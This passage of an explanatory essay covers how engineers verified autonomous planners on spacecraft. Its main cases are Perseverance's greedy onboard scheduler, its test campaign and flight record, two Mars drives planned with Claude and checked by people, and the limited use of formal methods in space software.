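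The model also needed an abstraction, because the signal counter could grow without limit. The researchers first made the counter start again after reaching 2. This kept the number of states small, but they had not proved that the change preserved every error. They later used a tool that replaced the counters with yes/no facts, such as whether two counters are equal, and justified each replacement automatically.

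Bernard and colleagues concentrated their tests on the domain models. Fewer than 10% of the problem reports about the planner concerned its search engine, which seems to support that choice. But the most serious failure in flight came from the executive's general-purpose code, so past bug counts were a poor guide to where the worst bug would be. They afterwards recommended formal verification of such code, which is expensive, but later missions can reuse the code and share the cost.

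### A planner simple enough to analyse

Perseverance's developers made the planner itself easier to reason about. Earlier Mars rovers followed a timetable from Earth, with fixed times for activities, heating and sleep. Operators allowed a large margin for each activity because they could not predict exactly how long it would take. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* cites a study in which the Curiosity rover's activities took, on average, 28% less time or energy than planned.

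Operators now send Perseverance a list of activities with priorities, permitted times and conditions. The onboard planner decides when to do each activity, when the rover should sleep and when to heat its motors and instruments. It revises the schedule when something unexpected happens, such as an activity failing or finishing early.

The scheduler is greedy. It takes the activities in order of priority, looks for a time that satisfies all the constraints, and places the activity there. It never moves an activity that it has already placed.

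Suppose the small rover has to take a one-hour panorama between 9:00 and 12:00, and a one-hour dust measurement from 9:00 to 10:00. It cannot do both at once, and the panorama has the higher priority. A greedy scheduler that uses the earliest free time puts the panorama at 9:00, which leaves no time for the measurement. A planner that backtracks would move the panorama to 10:00 and fit in both. With the greedy scheduler, the operators have to foresee the problem and give the measurement the higher priority.

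Perseverance's greedy scheduler does a predictable amount of work. For 20 activities, it makes 20 placements, while a search through every possible order could face 2.4 billion billion orders. It also fails less severely than the Remote Agent's planner, which could run out of time and return nothing. Perseverance's scheduler returns a schedule, but may leave out an activity for which there was room.

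The Mars 2020 rover's planner shares a slow processor with software that keeps the rover safe. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives an estimated target of 30 seconds or less for each scheduling run. A separate process runs once a second and can start activities a little earlier or later without a new schedule. Another mechanism limits how often the scheduler runs, so that it cannot take all the processor's time.

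The developers also worked out how the scheduler's running time grows. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives a formula of this form:

a·n + b·n² + c·n³

Here n is the number of activities, and a, b and c depend on factors such as the number of time intervals and heating periods. If those factors stay the same, doubling n multiplies the running time by at most eight. To show that the scheduler always finishes, the developers went through the algorithm and showed that the input to each part has a limited size.

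Chien lists this argument under informal methods. People reasoned about the algorithm, but no proof assistant checked the code. A programming mistake could still cause an endless loop, and the developers relied on code reviews, analysis tools and tests to prevent that.

### Replacing an equation with a table

One step had no such limit at first. A motor has to be warm before the rover uses it, and the time this takes depends on when heating starts, because Mars is colder early in the day. In a simple form, the planner has to find a starting time t for which

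t + h(t) = s

where h(t) is the heating time needed from t, and s is the time at which the activity begins. A root-finding algorithm solves such an equation by guessing t and improving the guess. The number of guesses varies, and some algorithms of this kind never settle on an answer.

The developers replaced root-finding with a table that the planner reads backwards. For the small rover, it might contain these rows:

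| Heating starts | Heating needed | Ready at |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 60 minutes | 9:00 |
| 8:10 | 56 minutes | 9:06 |
| 8:20 | 52 minutes | 9:12 |
| 8:30 | 48 minutes | 9:18 |

For a drive at 9:15, the latest start that leaves enough time is 8:20. If the engineers prepare a second table listing a starting time for each possible drive time, the planner needs only one lookup, which always takes the same time and is certain to finish. The heating runs a few minutes longer than necessary, since an exact solution would start at about 8:25.

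The developers also rejected an improvement because it would have been harder to verify. The scheduler takes time to run, so it cannot place a new activity in the next few moments, a period called the commit window. Predicting the length of each run could have shortened this window and saved time, but the developers judged that the gain did not justify the extra complexity and testing. They kept a window of fixed length.

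These choices made the planner less capable in theory but gave the engineers stronger evidence about it, mainly that it would produce a schedule in time. The schedule's safety still depends on the constraints and on the rover's models of energy and temperature, which the engineers had to test.

### Tests with plans from Mars

Most of the software tests took place in spring 2022, more than a year after Perseverance had landed. Parjan and Gaines count 154 requirements, which the engineers checked in 32 groups of tests called verification activities. The tests revealed 57 anomalies. The team resolved all of them, sometimes by giving operators a rule to follow instead of repairing the software. Several critical anomalies concerned heating.

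Reich and Chien later gave somewhat different totals: 35 verification activities with 182 test cases, 139 requirements and guidelines passed, and 59 problem reports. Neither source explains the difference, so the totals are better treated as a rough measure of the campaign's size.

The rover's engineers concentrated on testing individual functions, whereas the Earth Observing One team mainly varied whole scenarios. A rover's activities and surroundings are less predictable than a satellite's, and each revision of the schedule creates new possibilities. In one test of five interdependent activities, the engineers made the first fail. The planner dropped the third, which required the first to succeed, but still carried out the fourth and fifth.

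Under one requirement, the planner must treat a condition as false if it refers to an activity missing from the current and recent plans, even if the condition is that the activity has not been scheduled. A mistyped activity number can therefore keep an activity from running, but cannot let it run without its intended safeguard.

The engineers also converted plans that Perseverance had already carried out between its 100th and 600th Martian days. They ran the new planner on these in simulation, using records of real temperatures, battery levels and activity times. They used four main test systems:

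| Test system | Real parts | Simulated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | Planner software | Everything else |
| Workstation Testset | All flight software | Computer, battery, temperatures and hardware |
| Mission System Testbed | Flight software and computer | Battery, temperatures and hardware |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | None |

The old plans were a better guide to normal requests than invented ones. Because the team had the old plans, it cancelled formal Monte Carlo tests, in which a program draws many cases at random. Reich and Chien say that such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use since landing.

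Real plans cannot fully replace random tests, though. Operators wrote them for fixed timetables, and may write different plans when the rover can choose its own times. Five hundred days of plans may also miss a rare combination, such as a failed heater during an unusually long drive.

### From short trials to daily use

The team introduced the planner gradually. It ran full activities on the rover's twin on Earth in July and November 2022. From May to July 2023, it ran three short trials, which it called "toe-dips", on Perseverance itself. It held a final rehearsal on the twin in August. More than 150 staff completed training before the planner took over daily operations on 5 October 2023.

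The first release focused on saving energy for later days. A second release was to let the rover use the saved energy on the same day, for example for optional activities. The team could therefore test new functions on Earth while the first release was working on Mars.

The planner also removed margins that had protected later activities. Under the fixed timetable, a photograph that took too long used up the spare time allotted to it. With smaller margins, the same delay can push a drive past its latest allowed start time. Chien suggests setting a cutoff for the earlier activity, so that the rover abandons the photograph rather than the drive.

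The published totals have grown quickly:

| Up to | Plans | Martian days | Scheduling cycles | Activities carried out | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 6,917 | 7,810 | 13 km |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 10,688 | 11,864 | 17.4 km |
| December 2025 | over 400 | over 700 | about 16 a day | over 12,000 | over 20 km |

The January figures come from Reich and Chien, the September figures from Chien's 2025 talk, and the December figures from *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), a summary of a later talk. By September 2025, no anomaly had forced operators to return to the fixed timetable. They had chosen to return to it once, from 8 November to 1 December 2023, when the Sun lay between Earth and Mars and interfered with communication.

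### How much the Mars record supports

The planner's developers and testers reported all these figures themselves, and so chose what to count. That is no reason to think the figures false, but "no return to the old method" is a much weaker claim than "no failures". Reich and Chien report six anomalies discovered in flight by February 2025, or roughly one for every 43 plans.

If the 384 plans were independent and equally difficult, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.8% for the share of plans that force a return. Using the 10,688 scheduling cycles instead would give 0.03%, but successive cycles are not independent. Neither limit measures how often the planner produces poor schedules that operators can tolerate. The software probably also changed during this period, since Chien reports results for optional activities, which were part of the second release.

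The planner has made the rover more productive. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the work operators had directly requested. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity, paper finds* (2026) reports an increase in science productivity of more than 10%. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, also credit the software with reducing wasted time and energy.

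A gain of this kind is hard to measure by comparing the rover before and after October 2023, because it may have crossed easier ground later or visited sites with more to study. It is fairer to run the same requests under both methods, as Parjan and Gaines did in simulation for a series of long drives, using telemetry from 25 days in which Perseverance had followed the old timetable. Productivity is evidence of a planner's usefulness, but a planner could raise it by taking more risks.

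### Two drives planned with a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned with Anthropic's Claude models. These language models ran on Earth and planned where the rover should drive, whereas the onboard planner schedules its activities.

Human planners normally lay out a Mars rover's route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* illustrates the danger of driving on Mars with the rover Spirit, which drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. According to NASA's description, relayed by Kuthunur (2026) in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, Claude received the orbital images and slope data that human planners use, identified rocks, steep slopes and boulder fields, and then placed the waypoints.

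According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model created the route without input from human route planners. The team still checked the commands on a detailed simulation of the rover, its "digital twin", before sending them. R&D World reports that this check covered more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

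The rover evaluated alternative paths between Claude's waypoints as it moved, so Claude did not control every metre of these drives. NASA's (2026) map shows the planned and actual routes of the second drive as separate lines. The success therefore came from the waypoints, the simulation, the engineers' review and the rover's own navigation together. Judging the language model alone would require knowing how many routes it proposed, how many the checks rejected and what people changed before transmission.

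Two successful drives provide almost no information about the failure rate, since a method that failed 77% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twice. The demonstration is better evidence for having an unverified planner propose a route that other software and people check. This arrangement suits the task because the team on Earth has time to run a simulation before the rover moves. The simulation can catch only hazards that its map and its model of the ground contain, so both Claude and the digital twin could miss loose sand that looks firm from orbit.

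### Why formal methods played a limited part

Despite Spin's success with the Remote Agent, later missions made little use of model checking. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) reviews seven pieces of space software, including the planners on Deep Space 1, Earth Observing One and Perseverance. All seven relied mainly on testing and informal methods, such as code reviews and safety analyses. The formal methods used were usually static analysers, which search program code for common mistakes without running it. The main exceptions were model checking of critical code for the Remote Agent and Curiosity, and automatic code generation for Curiosity.

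Chien doesn't conclude that testing is enough. He cites defect rates after testing of 0.1 per thousand lines for the space shuttle's software, 1.4 in a broad survey, and 5 to 55 in military systems. Perseverance's planner has about 56,000 lines, so it would have about six remaining defects at the shuttle's rate and about 78 at the broad survey's rate. The number of test cases also grows quickly as a system becomes more complex.

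He gives four reasons why formal methods have nevertheless had a limited role:

- *Specification.* Engineers need a formal description of the program, of how it works and of what it must do. Writing these takes a great deal of effort, and the descriptions may themselves be wrong.
- *Representation.* Spacecraft combine geometry, continuous quantities such as energy, and several time scales. Many formal tools handle these poorly, especially together.
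- *Tractability.* A complete proof may require a search through too many states.
- *Expertise.* Few people know how to build a model that is both faithful and small enough to check. World-class specialists did this work for Curiosity.

The Remote Agent case supports the arguments about specification and expertise, since modelling took 12 times as long as verification. But it weakens the argument about cost. The analysis found errors that testing would probably have missed, and a deadlock of the same kind later stopped a spacecraft experiment. A dozen person-weeks is little effort for code that controls an expensive mission, although extending the analysis to the whole executive would have taken more.

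The difficulties also differ between parts of a planner. A domain model is already formal, so checking an interlock such as the small rover's brake and arm needs little extra specification. A rule about heating on Mars has to cover temperatures, durations and battery charge, and all four of Chien's reasons apply to it. Concurrency in the executive falls between these cases because its requirements, such as "no deadlock", are often easy to state, but someone still has to model the code.

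Perseverance's lookup table is another way around the tractability problem. The developers simplified the program until a short argument was enough, so they did not have to prove anything about the root-finding algorithm. This is possible only early in a project, before anyone depends on the more complicated version.

The shortage of expertise may also be easing. Language models have since helped write verified checkers and formal proofs about planning, which was not possible in practice when Chien wrote. This makes proofs easier to produce, but people still have to decide whether the specification expresses what the mission needs. Chien remained optimistic and called formal methods an essential tool for future space software.

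### The planners that never flew

Flight records leave out every planner that managers judged too risky to use. Suppose ten projects each build a planner, and five have a serious fault. Managers stop four of the faulty planners and approve the other six for flight. Five of those six succeed, so the recorded success rate is 83%, even though half of the ten planners were faulty.

The 83% figure covers only planners that have passed this kind of review. It does not justify skipping the review, because an unreviewed planner has only a 50% chance of being sound. The record also cannot show whether the reviewers were too strict, because nobody learns how a rejected planner would have performed.

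Even after a planner is approved, people choose the conditions in which it runs. The Remote Agent's team redesigned its scenario to avoid known conflicts between constraints, and a single command could shut the agent down. Perseverance's operators follow the test team's rules for avoiding certain anomalies, and chose the fixed timetable for the weeks when they could not easily intervene. Both records therefore come from conditions in which people expected the planner to work.

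The 384 plans are relevant to another rover to the extent that it uses the same software, faces similar conditions and has operators who follow the same rules. They provide very little evidence about using the planner during a communication blackout, because Perseverance's operators switched it off during blackouts.
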